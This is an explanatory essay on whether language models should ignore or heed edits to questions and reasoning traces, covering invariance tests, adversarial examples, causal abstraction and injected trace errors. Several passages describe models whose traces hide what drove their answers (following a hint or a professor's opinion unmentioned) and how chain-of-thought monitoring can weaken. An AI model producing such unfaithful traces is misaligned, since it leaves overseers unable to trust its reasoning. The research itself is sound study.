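# Which changes to its reasoning a model should ignore and which it should heed

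## What can change in a reasoning problem, and what each change should do

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one piece at a time, each depending on the text before it. On arithmetic or logic problems, most of them write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace. Older models wrote one when a user told them to "think step by step"; newer ones, known as reasoning models, learn to do so in training that rewards right answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a trace helps because it splits a problem into smaller ones, which the model solves and then combines.

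A trace also looks like an explanation of the answer, and whether it really is one has become a research question of its own. A common way to investigate is to change something and watch the answer. That only works if one knows beforehand what the answer ought to do, which is less obvious than it sounds. A shopping problem is enough to show why:

> Pens cost $3 each. Ana buys 4 pens and pays with a $20 note. How much change does she get?

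A model's trace might run "4 × 3 = 12, 20 − 12 = 8", and its answer is $8.

### Where a change can enter

An experimenter can edit the question itself: its wording, the order of its sentences, or the facts in it.

A change can also add a cue and leave the question as it is. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) define a cue as text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. Their standard example is "I believe the answer is B", but an earlier answer in the same conversation can also be a cue. In Ana's case the cue might be "I think she gets $7 back". It doesn't change the pens or the money, so the right answer is still 8. Cues are sometimes right, though, so Gupta and colleagues do not want a model to ignore them all.

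Finally, an experimenter can change the trace by stopping the model partway, rewriting a step, and letting the model continue from the altered text. This requires the raw trace, which *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from the summary that some providers release instead and from the explanation that the user sees. A summary can drop hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, the passages that would show how a model dealt with a mistake.

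The same false line can turn up in more than one of these places. Barez and colleagues imagine a question about the perimeter of a triangle with the wrong sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" added to it. A model may copy the sum into its last step and conclude 32 without mentioning where the number came from. A model might reasonably treat the line differently in the question, where it is someone else's assertion, than in the trace, where it appears as the model's own work. In practice the boundary is blurry, because a wrong step that the model did not write can also end up in the middle of its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) lists several ways this can happen, including through the output of a software tool, a retrieved document, or another AI agent's trace.

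### Ana's pens under six changes

| Change | What the experimenter does | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wording | "Ana hands over a $20 note for 4 pens at $3 apiece. What does she get back?" | 8 |
| (b) Order | Puts the $20 note first and the price of a pen last | 8 |
| (c) Irrelevant fact | Adds "Her brother owns 5 pencils" | 8 |
| (d) Changed premise | Replaces the $20 note with a $50 note | 38 |
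| (e) Corrupted premise | Replaces the $20 note with a $10 note | An objection: the note does not cover the bill |
| (f) Injected error | Writes "4 × 3 = 14" into the trace | Disputed: 6 if the model follows the error, 8 if it corrects it |

Five classes of change matter most in what follows: wording, order, irrelevant facts, corrupted premises and injected errors. The $50 note is an ordinary change of premise, outside these five classes. It is included as a check, because a program that always printed "8" would pass (a), (b) and (c).

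Nobody seriously disputes the answers to (a) through (d), as long as the edit did what the experimenter intended. An added fact about a $1 discount on pens, for example, would be relevant. Changing the order is harmless in Ana's problem, but swapping the two names in "Is X south of Y?" reverses the meaning. Careful experimenters check their edits for such mistakes. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, generated 5,673 altered versions of 100 school arithmetic problems, but only 4,473 passed automatic checks on, for instance, whether the numbers were preserved and whether a reworded problem still meant the same.

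A relevant change doesn't always change the right answer. If Ana buys 3 pens at $4 each, both numbers have changed and both matter, but the answer is still 8. Whether the answer should change depends on the target function, the rule that assigns the right answer to each version of the problem and sometimes assigns the same answer to two versions.

The $10 note is a different sort of case because the subtraction still works, but it gives −2, and change can't be negative. A good reply points out that Ana is $2 short. Golsefid tested whether models flag this kind of impossibility. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 7–8% of impossible premises, while Microsoft's small phi4-mini did so for 47%. Yet all four objected to 92–95% of questions that lacked a necessary number. The prompt always asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections,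 but it did not stop the models from objecting to missing information. A likelier explanation is that models can still complete the calculation when a number is impossible, but not when it is missing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

After the error is injected, the model's reasoning so far includes the false line 4 × 3 = 14. The model can use the wrong number and write 20 − 14 = 6, which is error propagation. It can write that 4 × 3 is actually 12 and start again, which is a stated correction. Or it can write 20 − 12 = 8 as the next line without mentioning the error, which is a silent correction. Jia and Mu put errors into the traces of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, on school problems much like Ana's. Silent corrections made up 94.5% of the continuations, stated corrections 1.6% and propagated errors 3.9%.

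Papers differ on whether that is a good result. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took a changed answer as a sign that a model uses its trace. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) and von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, instead count recovery as success.

### Correct, robust and faithful

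Part of the dispute comes from confusing correctness, robustness and faithfulness. An answer is correct if it matches the target function, and robust if it stays the same under changes that should not matter. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its answer. For Barez and colleagues, a faithful trace must identify the factors that drove the answer and describe correctly how they fit together, but it need not list every internal operation. A trace that accurately reports bad reasoning is still faithful.

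Each property can occur without the other two. For example, a model can give a correct answer because a user added "I believe the answer is 8" to the pen problem, and the model copied the 8 and wrote some arithmetic to match. Had the user written 7, the model would have answered 7, and the trace doesn't show where the number came from. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a trigonometry problem included the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. Correct answers can also be fragile without any cue. In the tests of *FormInv* (2026), a protocol that rephrases mathematical statements, Anthropic's Claude Haiku reached 86% accuracy, but its answer depended on the phrasing for half of the theorems that it could get right.

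If robustness were all that mattered, a model could do perfectly by answering D to every multiple-choice question and making up a reason each time, because no cue for another letter would change its answer. Gupta and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. One of their training methods left the small model Gemma-2-2B choosing D on 54% of questions that contained no cue, which made it look more resistant to cues than it was. They then adopted a stricter count, which treated every wrong answer as following the cue and left out questions whose right answer was the letter the model chose most often. Under this count, the method removed only 18% of the harmful cue-following for cues placed just after the answer options, while a rival method removed 36%.

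A reasoning trace can be faithful even when the reasoning is bad. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. Without a cue, it correctly chose the Mississippian. When told that a Stanford professor favoured the Hohokam, it wrote that Mississippian seemed the best fit, that it should respect the professor's choice, and that the answer was therefore Hohokam. The answer is wrong, but the trace shows that the model deferred to the professor. A grader who looks only at answers could not distinguish this response from another in which the model asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and did not mention the professor.

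Chua and Evans test only one aspect of faithfulness, whether a trace mentions the influence of a cue. More generally, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* that consistent behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to reflect the internal computation. Tests of this kind can therefore show that a trace is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

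### Reacting too much and reacting too little

A model can fail Ana's problem by answering 7 after a rewording, or by still answering 8 after the $20 note becomes a $50 note. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes both failures in neural networks that classify images. These networks were well known to be too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task, but they also responded too little to changes that mattered. The researchers could alter what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal activity.

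Language models have the second problem as well. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered No in 198 of 200 attempts. They then swapped the names, so that the right answer became Yes, and it still answered No in 126 of 200. In one trace for the original question, the model compared hemispheres. In one for the swapped question, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Over 4,834 such pairs, the share showing this kind of systematic bias ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models favour Yes or No in advance and then find reasons, though they allow that rewording a question might instead lead a model to recall different facts.

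An experimenter who tests for only one of these failures will give high scores to models that commit the other. The program that always prints "8" would score perfectly on a test of invariance to irrelevant changes, as would a model that changes its answer after every edit on a test of whether it notices relevant ones.

Both failures matter to people who oversee models by reading their traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and other institutions, recommended searching traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while conceding that the method misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) described reading traces as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But if a model would give the same answer whatever its trace contained, a trace with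 no sign of misbehaviour is weak reassurance. If a professor's opinion can change the answer without appearing in the trace, an overseer who reads the trace will miss what caused the answer.

Even a faithful trace may not help a particular reader. Li and colleagues asked a jury of language models to grade another model's security analysis of computer code, giving the jury both the code and the reference answer. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, whereas always giving the most common grade would have matched it 53% of the time.

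Models' reasoning may soon become harder for overseers to monitor. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts the same trend from two imperfect indicators: how much a model can do without writing a trace, and how far it can control what its trace contains. In the example of Ana's pens, a model that can work out the change without writing anything down doesn't need the line "4 × 3 = 12", so altering the 12 to 14 need not mislead it.

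## Formal definitions of changes to ignore and changes to heed

The expected answers for Ana's pens came from working out what each change did to the sum. That works for six changes, but researchers need a general rule to test a model on thousands of questions. Software engineers already had something close to one.

### Tests borrowed from software engineering

Engineers often have to test a program without knowing its correct output. One solution is metamorphic testing, in which they run the program on two related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models in a method called CheckList.

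In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that shouldn't matter and expects the same output. A program that judges whether a tweet is positive or negative should give the same verdict when a customer asks an airline to fly to Canada instead of Cuba. Google's commercial program from 2019 failed 20.8% of such location tests. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the output in a known direction or to a known value. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, but Google's program rated tweets noticeably more positive after such insults in 34.6% of cases. Neither test requires knowing whether the original tweet was positive, so both work on unlabelled text.

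*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on edits that change the right answer. Experts made the smallest changes they could, by hand, to test questions from ten datasets. One question is which of two events came first in the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the answer. A contrast set is a group of such edited versions of one question, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. Models did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25% on some datasets. Gardner and colleagues point out that passing proves less than failing, because nobody can write down every small edit to a question.

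Both methods use the same rule. T(x) is the target function's answer to a question x, and f(x) is the model's answer. An edit turns x into x′.

- If T(x′) = T(x), the model should ignore the edit: f(x′) = f(x).
- If T(x′) ≠ T(x), the model should change its answer to T(x′).

The same kind of edit can be a change to ignore in one case and a change to heed in another. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether models could tell if two questions have the same meaning. Swapping the names in "Is Nicole related to Heather?" does not change its meaning, but swapping them in "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" does. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, failed every test case of both kinds.

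If the model was right about x, both lines require f(x′) = T(x′). They cannot contradict each other, because T gives each question one answer. If the model was wrong about x, it must repeat its mistake to satisfy the first line, so a model can score perfectly on invariance tests and still be wrong every time.

### Two names for a wrong answer

Jacobsen and colleagues, whose work on image classifiers was discussed earlier, formalized the rule. They call the target function an oracle, which could be a human judge. A change to the input is "semantic" if it changes the oracle's answer and "nuisance" if it does not. Only the answer counts, so if Ana buys 3 pens at $4 each instead of 4 at $3, the change is a nuisance, just like a rewording, because the total is still $12.

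They then define two kinds of adversarial example, meaning an input built to make a model fail. In both, someone constructs a new input, x*, from an original input x.

- A perturbation-based adversarial example changes the model's answer to a wrong one: f(x*) ≠ f(x) and f(x*) ≠ T(x*).
- An invariance-based adversarial example changes the right answer while the model's stays put: T(x*) ≠ T(x) but f(x*) = f(x).

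One wrong answer can fit both definitions. If a model answers 8 when Ana pays with a $50 note, the answer shows excessive invariance relative to the original question with the $20 note, because the note changed and the answer did not. If the same model answers 38 to another wording of the $50 question, the 8 also shows excessive sensitivity relative to that wording. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish the two errors mainly by their reference point. Whether a report calls a model "too sensitive" or "too invariant" therefore depends partly on which pairs of questions the experimenter chose to compare.

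### What goes wrong when "small" stands in for "harmless"

Applying these definitions requires asking the oracle about every edited input, which is slow and expensive when the oracle is a person. Most research on adversarial examples instead set a maximum edit size, usually written ε, and assumed that no edit below it changes the right answer. Training then rewards a classifier for giving the same answer everywhere within distance ε of each training example.

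Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed what happens when the assumption is false. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class. Ordinary distances between images are not aligned. The argument then goes as follows:

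1. Take an image x, and let ε* be the size of the smallest edit that turns it into another class. Call the resulting image x₂.
2. Because the distance is misaligned, some other image x₁ belongs to the same class as x but lies further away than ε*.
3. If ε is smaller than ε*, training gives no protection at x₁. The classifier may get it wrong, and would then be too sensitive.
4. If ε is larger than ε*, a classifier that has learned its lesson treats x₂ like x. It is then wrong about x₂, and too invariant.

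No choice of ε prevents both errors. The same is true of text if distance is the number of changed characters. Changing "$20" to "$50" alters one character and moves Ana's answer from 8 to 38, while the rewording in the earlier table alters dozens of characters and leaves the answer at 8. A model that has learned to ignore every one-character edit will miss the change to $50, and may still wrongly change its answer after the rewording.

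Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and at the time the only image task on which classifiers had become strongly robust. One classifier came with a proof that it would keep at least 87% accuracy on test images even if every pixel shifted by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used an algorithm to edit 100 images within this limit to resemble other digits, then asked people what they saw. The classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one researcher edited by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it rests on the false assumption that no shift of this size can turn one digit into another.

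Robust classifiers also did worse than an undefended one. On the 0.4 edits that had changed what people saw, the undefended network matched the new labels 51% of the time, while a robust model called Binary-ABS matched them 8% of the time. Among otherwise similar classifiers, those trained with a larger ε did worse on edits that changed the digit.

Standard accuracy tests revealed none of this. The digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, so it may contain no images on the border between two digits. Crude features can also predict its labels. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally, and small edits barely change it. A classifier can therefore be accurate and robust on MNIST for reasons that have little to do with the shape of digits.

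Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern in language. They tested whether BERT and RoBERTa could tell when one sentence follows from another. An attack with synonyms succeeded if it changed the model's prediction, and an attack with an antonym succeeded if the prediction stayed the same. In one example, both sentences said, in different words, that employers were still driving. After an attack replaced "employers" with "employee" in the second sentence, BERT still predicted with 99.5% confidence that it followed from the first.

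| Training of BERT | Synonym attacks that succeeded | Antonym attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| SAFER, which trains on random synonym swaps | 11% | 63% |
| A2T, another method of adversarial training | 22% | 57% |
| Balanced training on synonyms and antonyms | 26% | 34% |

SAFER made BERT much better at ignoring synonyms but somewhat worse at detecting antonyms. Antonym detection worsened more in RoBERTa, where successful antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%. Balanced training moves the model's internal representation of a sentence closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. It reduced both kinds of failure relative to ordinary training, but was much less effective than SAFER against synonyms.

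A2T cut successful synonym attacks by about two fifths without increasing antonym failures, so not every kind of robustness training has this tradeoff. The tradeoff comes from using a distance in place of the target function, and it seems to get worse the more strongly training targets that distance. The numbers in the table are rough, because an automatic swap sometimes does the opposite of what it should. For example, replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" swaps in a synonym but changes the meaning.

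### A long series of small edits

The tradeoff concerned invariance near each training example. A stronger requirement would be that no edit below a certain size may change the answer, whatever the starting point.

Suppose Ana's question is changed to "Can she afford the pens?" The pens cost $12 and she has $20, so the answer is yes. If she loses her money one cent at a time, the answer should stay yes for the first 800 steps and change to no at step 801, when she goes from $12.00 to $11.99. But if no one-cent change may alter the answer, then it is still yes at $19.99, therefore at $19.98, and so on, so it is still yes after 1,000 steps, when she has $10.

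In symbols, a series of questions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each step is small enough gives

> f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ)

so any two questions that such a series connects must get the same answer. Since one can turn any text into any other by changing, adding or deleting one character at a time, a model that ignored every single-character edit would give one answer to every question ever asked. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe this extreme case, a classifier with a constant output. It has no perturbation-based adversarial examples at all, and unlimited exposure to invariance-based ones.

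The argument does not threaten invariance itself, because if every step preserves the right answer, the whole series does too. Chen and colleagues, however, accepted a replacement word if its similarity score to the original was high enough. Similarity does not carry over from one step to the next as equality does, so a chain of replacements could pass such a check at every step while the meaning drifts away. An experimenter who generates paraphrases of paraphrases should therefore compare each one with the original question, not just with the previous version.

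Tramèr and colleagues' definitions restrict the requirement to the neighbourhood of real examples. This breaks the chain, because the requirement no longer covers the questions in the middle. But if two examples with different right answers lie within ε of each other, no classifier can meet the requirement and also be right about both, and the experts who write contrast sets produce such close pairs on purpose. A weaker requirement, that small edits should have small effects, can work for numerical answers, as when Ana's change falls by a cent for each cent she loses, but yes-or-no answers have to change abruptly somewhere.

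### What a causal model adds

A model can better judge whether to heed a change by which quantity in the problem changed than by how much text changed, which is a poor guide. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which algorithms a neural network runs internally.

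A causal model, in the deterministic version that they use, is a set of variables together with a mechanism that computes each variable from others. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for example by fixing a variable at a chosen value. Ana's problem needs two steps:

> C = N × P
>
> A = M − C

N is the number of pens, P the price of each, M the money she hands over, C the total cost and A her change. We call this small model H, for high-level. The language model, which we call L for low-level, is also a causal model, but an enormous one. Its variables are the words of the question and all the numbers inside the network.

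To compare them, one needs a function δ that turns an input of L into an input of H, a function τ that turns a complete state of L into a state of H, and a function ω that turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Write L(b; i) for the state that L reaches on input b under intervention i. H is then an exact simplification of L, in the formulation of Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, if

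> τ(L(b; i)) = H(δ(b); ω(i))

for every input b and every intervention i under consideration. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates first, then intervenes on the simple model and runs that. Both routes must arrive at the same place, or, as mathematicians say, the operations must commute. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) also requires τ to be surjective, which means that every state of H is the translation of some state of L. Without this, H could contain states to which nothing in the network corresponds.

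Interpretability researchers use the condition to check a description of a network. We can also choose H and the translations ourselves and require the language model L to satisfy the equation. An edit to the question is then an intervention on L's input words, and ω determines what the edit means in H.

| Edit to Ana's question | Intervention on H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | None | 12 | 8 |
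| "Her brother owns 5 pencils" | None | 12 | 8 |
| $50 note | M ← 50 | 12 | 38 |
| 5 pens | N ← 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 pens at $4 | N ← 3, P ← 4 | 12 | 8 |

Once H is chosen, the model should ignore every edit that corresponds to no intervention, and H determines the new answer for the others. H also distinguishes two cases that the oracle definition treated as the same. Changing the purchase to 3 pens at $4 leaves the answer at 8, as a rewording does, but it changes two variables. A model that missed this edit would still get the right answer by luck.

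H also makes predictions about the inside of the network. Suppose some part of it seems to hold the cost C. The experimenter runs the network on a second question, in which Ana buys 5 pens and pays with a $50 note, and records the activity of that part, which should represent 15. The experimenter then runs the original question and copies the recorded activity into the same part. A network that works as H does will compute 20 − 15 and answer 5, which is not the right answer to either question. This is an interchange intervention, and the share of such swaps in which the network and H agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives the usual argument for interchange interventions, which is that each part of the network only takes on values it would have for some real input. This is not true when the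 experimenter adds noise.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers, X, Y and Z, perfectly, then tested several high-level models of its computation. Up to layer 4, the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had added them all. In between, no model with a partial sum fitted every input, though "first X + Y, then add Z" fitted better than the other orders. A model that adds all three at once scored perfectly at every layer, but only because it doesn't specify how the sum is computed.

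As they note, infinitely many algorithms solve any task. One could also find Ana's change by starting from 20 and subtracting 3 four times, which gives 17, 14, 11 and then 8. Every correct algorithm produces the same answer as H to an edited question, but the algorithms differ in which intermediate quantities they compute, and so in what should happen when someone alters one. The subtraction method never computes the 12, so it doesn't determine what should follow in a trace where the 12 has become 14.

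### Someone has to supply the target function

A better distance could fix the approach based on ε only if it were aligned with the oracle, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task. With an aligned distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of its nearest example. That label would always be right, by the definition of alignment. Causal abstraction depends on the target function just as much, since H for Ana's pens is itself a solution to the problem.

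A target function can also have gaps. H returns −2 for the $10 note, although the expected response in the earlier table is an objection. Tramèr and colleagues' oracle has an extra label for images that show no digit, but their definition of invariance-based examples excludes these images. A similar label for impossible questions would specify that a model should object, but not what a good objection contains.

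It can take work to tell whether a fact is irrelevant. The brother's pencils obviously don't matter, but an extra clue in a logic puzzle is irrelevant only if the other clues already determine the answer, and checking this may require solving the puzzle. Other invariances are much easier to establish. For example, a careful editor can reword a question without knowing its answer.

Changes that a model should heed tend to be harder to produce than changes it should ignore. Gardner and colleagues relied on experts because, in most cases, automating such edits requires a model that can already do the task. Generated arithmetic problems are an exception, since a program can recompute the answer. Elsewhere, it is easier to collect thousands of edits that a model should ignore than thousands that it should heed, and a training set with too many of the first kind pushes a model in the same direction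 as SAFER pushed BERT.

The experimenter's choice of comparison also affects what the task is. In one standard task, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues observe that if the comparison sentence replaces one of these names with a random name, the task becomes choosing "Mary" over a random name, which is different from producing "Mary" unprompted.

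Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, raise a more basic difficulty. Interventions belong to a mathematical model, while experimenters perform actions, so someone has to say which action counts as which intervention. In an imagined dialogue, Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on one quantity, and whenever his results disagree, she tells him that he performed the wrong intervention. If actions are translated into interventions in this circular way, no experiment can refute a model that fits the undisturbed data. The paper lists several properties that one would want from a translation between actions and interventions, and proves that any translation with all of them is circular.

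The equivalent mistake here would be to count an edit as a mere rewording because the model's answer stayed the same. No model could then fail an invariance test. Classifying the edits before seeing any answers avoids this mistake.

### Writing the demands as consistency constraints

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a common form for demands like these and want developers to train language models on them directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. But a model that gives in to users' opinions may look reasonable in each conversation, so the problem appears only when someone compares two.

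Some constraints in their framework compare a model's descriptions of itself with its behaviour. Those that compare its answers to related questions have the form "if the questions stand in relation R, the answers must stand in relation S". For these, a consistency function φ is 0 if the model's answers obey the constraint and −1 if they violate it. For a change g to the question, the two most important cases are

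> invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)
>
> equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

where g′ is a matching change to the answer. If g adds $30 to Ana's note, g′ adds $30 to her change. The tester needs to know neither 8 nor 38, only that they should differ by 30. This makes some tests of sensitivity as cheap as tests of invariance, and it demands more than CheckList's example of the insulted airline, which only ruled out a move in the wrong direction.

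A model can satisfy the constraints and still be wrong. Equivariance rules out the program that always prints "8", but not a model that always gives Ana a dollar too much. That model answers 9 to the original question and every rewording, and 39 for the $50 note, so its answers are fully consistent. Pres and colleagues therefore combine φ with the ordinary training objective. Developers can treat the constraint as absolute, add it to the objective with a weight λ that sets how much consistency counts, or find the closest pattern of answers that obeys the constraint and move the model towards it.

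Critics might object that this only moves the difficulty into specifying R and S. Pres and colleagues answer that checking whether two responses are consistent is easier than producing consistent responses, and that language models can do the checking. This answer is convincing for rewordings, but less convincing when deciding whether R holds requires solving the problem, as with the logic puzzle.

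Pres and colleagues' examples show how easily a constraint can require the wrong thing. One requires that if two statements contradict each other, the model's verdicts on them must also contradict each other. Taken literally, this rules out calling both false. But "Ana paid with a $20 note" and "Ana paid with a $50 note" contradict each other, and both are false if she paid with a $10 note. Another constraint requires the same answer whatever preference the user reveals. This keeps a model from adopting users' mistakes, but if the constraint covers users' opinions about the answer, it also keeps the model from learning from those who are right. Pres and colleagues do not want perfectly consistent models, and they leave open when consistency becomes harmfully rigid.

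The framework extends to reasoning traces. If a trace presents the price of a pen as decisive, an experimenter can change the price and check whether the answer responds as the trace implies. But specifying φ does not guarantee that different constraints are compatible. Constraints on questions are compatible if they all derive from one target function. For an altered trace, one developer could require the answer to follow the altered step while another requires it to stay correct, and no model can satisfy both when those answers differ.

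## Why an injected error creates conflicting demands

Let q be a question and c′ a trace into which an experimenter has injected an error, such as "4 × 3 = 14" in the problem about Ana's pens. The right answer is still T(q), here 8, while the altered trace implies a different answer, a(c′), here 6. If f(q, c′) is the answer the model gives, then

- strict dependence on the trace requires f(q, c′) = a(c′);
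- robustness requires f(q, c′) = T(q).

Experimenters choose errors that lead to a wrong answer, so a(c′) ≠ T(q), and no model can satisfy both demands. The argument doesn't depend on any facts about language models, so better training cannot remove the conflict.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer 6 on one attempt and 8 on the next, but the probabilities of the two answers still can't add up to more than 1. Von Recum and colleagues sample eight continuations of each altered trace and count a model as robust on a problem if at least five are right. A robust model can therefore follow the error in at most three of the eight, so a high robustness score guarantees a low score for strict dependence on the same traces.

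Weakening the dependence requirement does little to resolve the conflict. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes tests in which an unchanged answer after an edit suggests that the edited steps played no causal part. Such a test accepts any new answer for Ana's change, not just 6, as long as it differs from 8. But if the model was right to begin with, robustness requires it to answer 8 again. *LIFT* (2025) uses a graded measure, the drop in the log-probability of the original answer when a step changes, and trains models to increase that drop. A model that gives the answer 8 a probability of 99% both before and after the edit scores zero on this measure.

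### Two causal models that agree until someone interferes

The two requirements come from different views of how a trace should work. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides problem solving into an instruction, a trace and an answer. Its ideal is a straight chain, in which the instruction shapes the trace and the trace alone determines the answer. In "full connection", the instruction also affects the answer directly. Language models can always do this, because the question is still in their context when they write the answer.

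For Ana's pens, compare a straight chain with one that checks the written step against the question:

> straight chain: answer = 20 − written cost
>
> checked chain: answer = 20 − written cost if that equals 4 × 3, and otherwise 20 − (4 × 3)

With 12 in the trace, both chains give 8. With 14, the straight chain gives 6 and the checked chain still gives 8. In causal abstraction, these are two different high-level models that predict different answers for the same intervention. The contradiction goes away once an experimenter specifies which one the language model is supposed to implement, because only one answer is then right.

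A perfect checked chain gives 8 whatever the written cost is, so its answers alone can't distinguish it from a model that never looks at the trace. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) runs into this ambiguity. Where edits to a trace had little effect, it lists two possible explanations: reduced faithfulness, because the model had memorised the answers, and an ability to correct errors in the trace.

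Whether a model's reasoning is judged good or bad can therefore depend on which behaviour is treated as ideal. When Bao and colleagues randomised the numbers in GPT-3.5's traces on school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8%, and they classed its reasoning as the ideal chain. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) randomised GPT-4's traces on the same kind of problem, and its accuracy barely changed, from 94.6% to 93.2%. A misleading hint in the instruction had no effect either, so they concluded that GPT-4 resembled a model that recites memorised answers. On three-digit multiplication, the same change to the traces cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, and they classed its reasoning as ideal.

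GPT-4 may well have memorised some of the school problems, but a model that noticed the nonsense in the trace and worked out the answer from the question would have produced the same figures. Changing the numbers in the questions before damaging the traces would help separate the two explanations, because memorised answers would then be wrong. Without such a control, the classification favours models that cannot repair a damaged trace.

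Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, start from a picture closer to full connection. For each step of a trace, they find a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the question. Dependence on that set counts as faithful, and dependence on any other earlier step counts as unfaithful. For example, the line "20 − 12 = 8" follows from the earlier line "4 × 3 = 12" and the $20 note in the question. Taking the $20 directly from the question doesn't count as unfaithful, but also depending on a guess that the model had written down and abandoned would. Because the measure classifies only dependence on earlier steps, it can't identify a trace as decoration when the model's answer depends on the question alone.

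Requiring a model to answer only from its written reasoning means accepting wrong answers that it could have avoided by rereading the question. The model can avoid these errors without abandoning the reasoning in three main ways: it can weigh a written step as evidence, correct the step and say so, or treat steps it can check differently from steps it can't.

### Weighing the written step as evidence

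Suppose the trace gives 14 for the cost, and the model recomputes it and gets 12. Each figure is evidence about the true cost. Let r be the probability that a written step is right and s the probability that a recomputation is right. Assume that their errors are independent, that all N possible costs were equally likely beforehand, and that a wrong figure is equally likely to be any of the N − 1 wrong values.

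1. If the true cost is 14, the written step was right, with probability r, and the recomputation went wrong and happened to land on 12, with probability (1 − s)/(N − 1).
2. If the true cost is 12, the written step went wrong and landed on 14, with probability (1 − r)/(N − 1), and the recomputation was right, with probability s.
3. Since both costs were equally likely beforehand, the odds for the written value over the recomputed one are the ratio of these two products. The N − 1 cancels, which leaves

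> odds = r(1 − s) / ((1 − r)s)

*Data Fusion* (2015) generalizes this calculation to any number of sources that disagree about a value. With two sources, the calculation reduces to believing the written step if r is greater than s, and the recomputation if s is greater than r.

The figures here are made up for illustration. If r = 0.99 and s = 0.9, the odds are 11 to 1 in favor of the written value, so a model that overrules its trace will usually replace a correct value with a wrong one. If r = 0.95 and s = 0.999, the odds are about 53 to 1 in favor of the recomputed value. The second pair is surely more realistic for a calculation as easy as 4 × 3, but the first could be more realistic for a long calculation that the model would have to redo in a single step.

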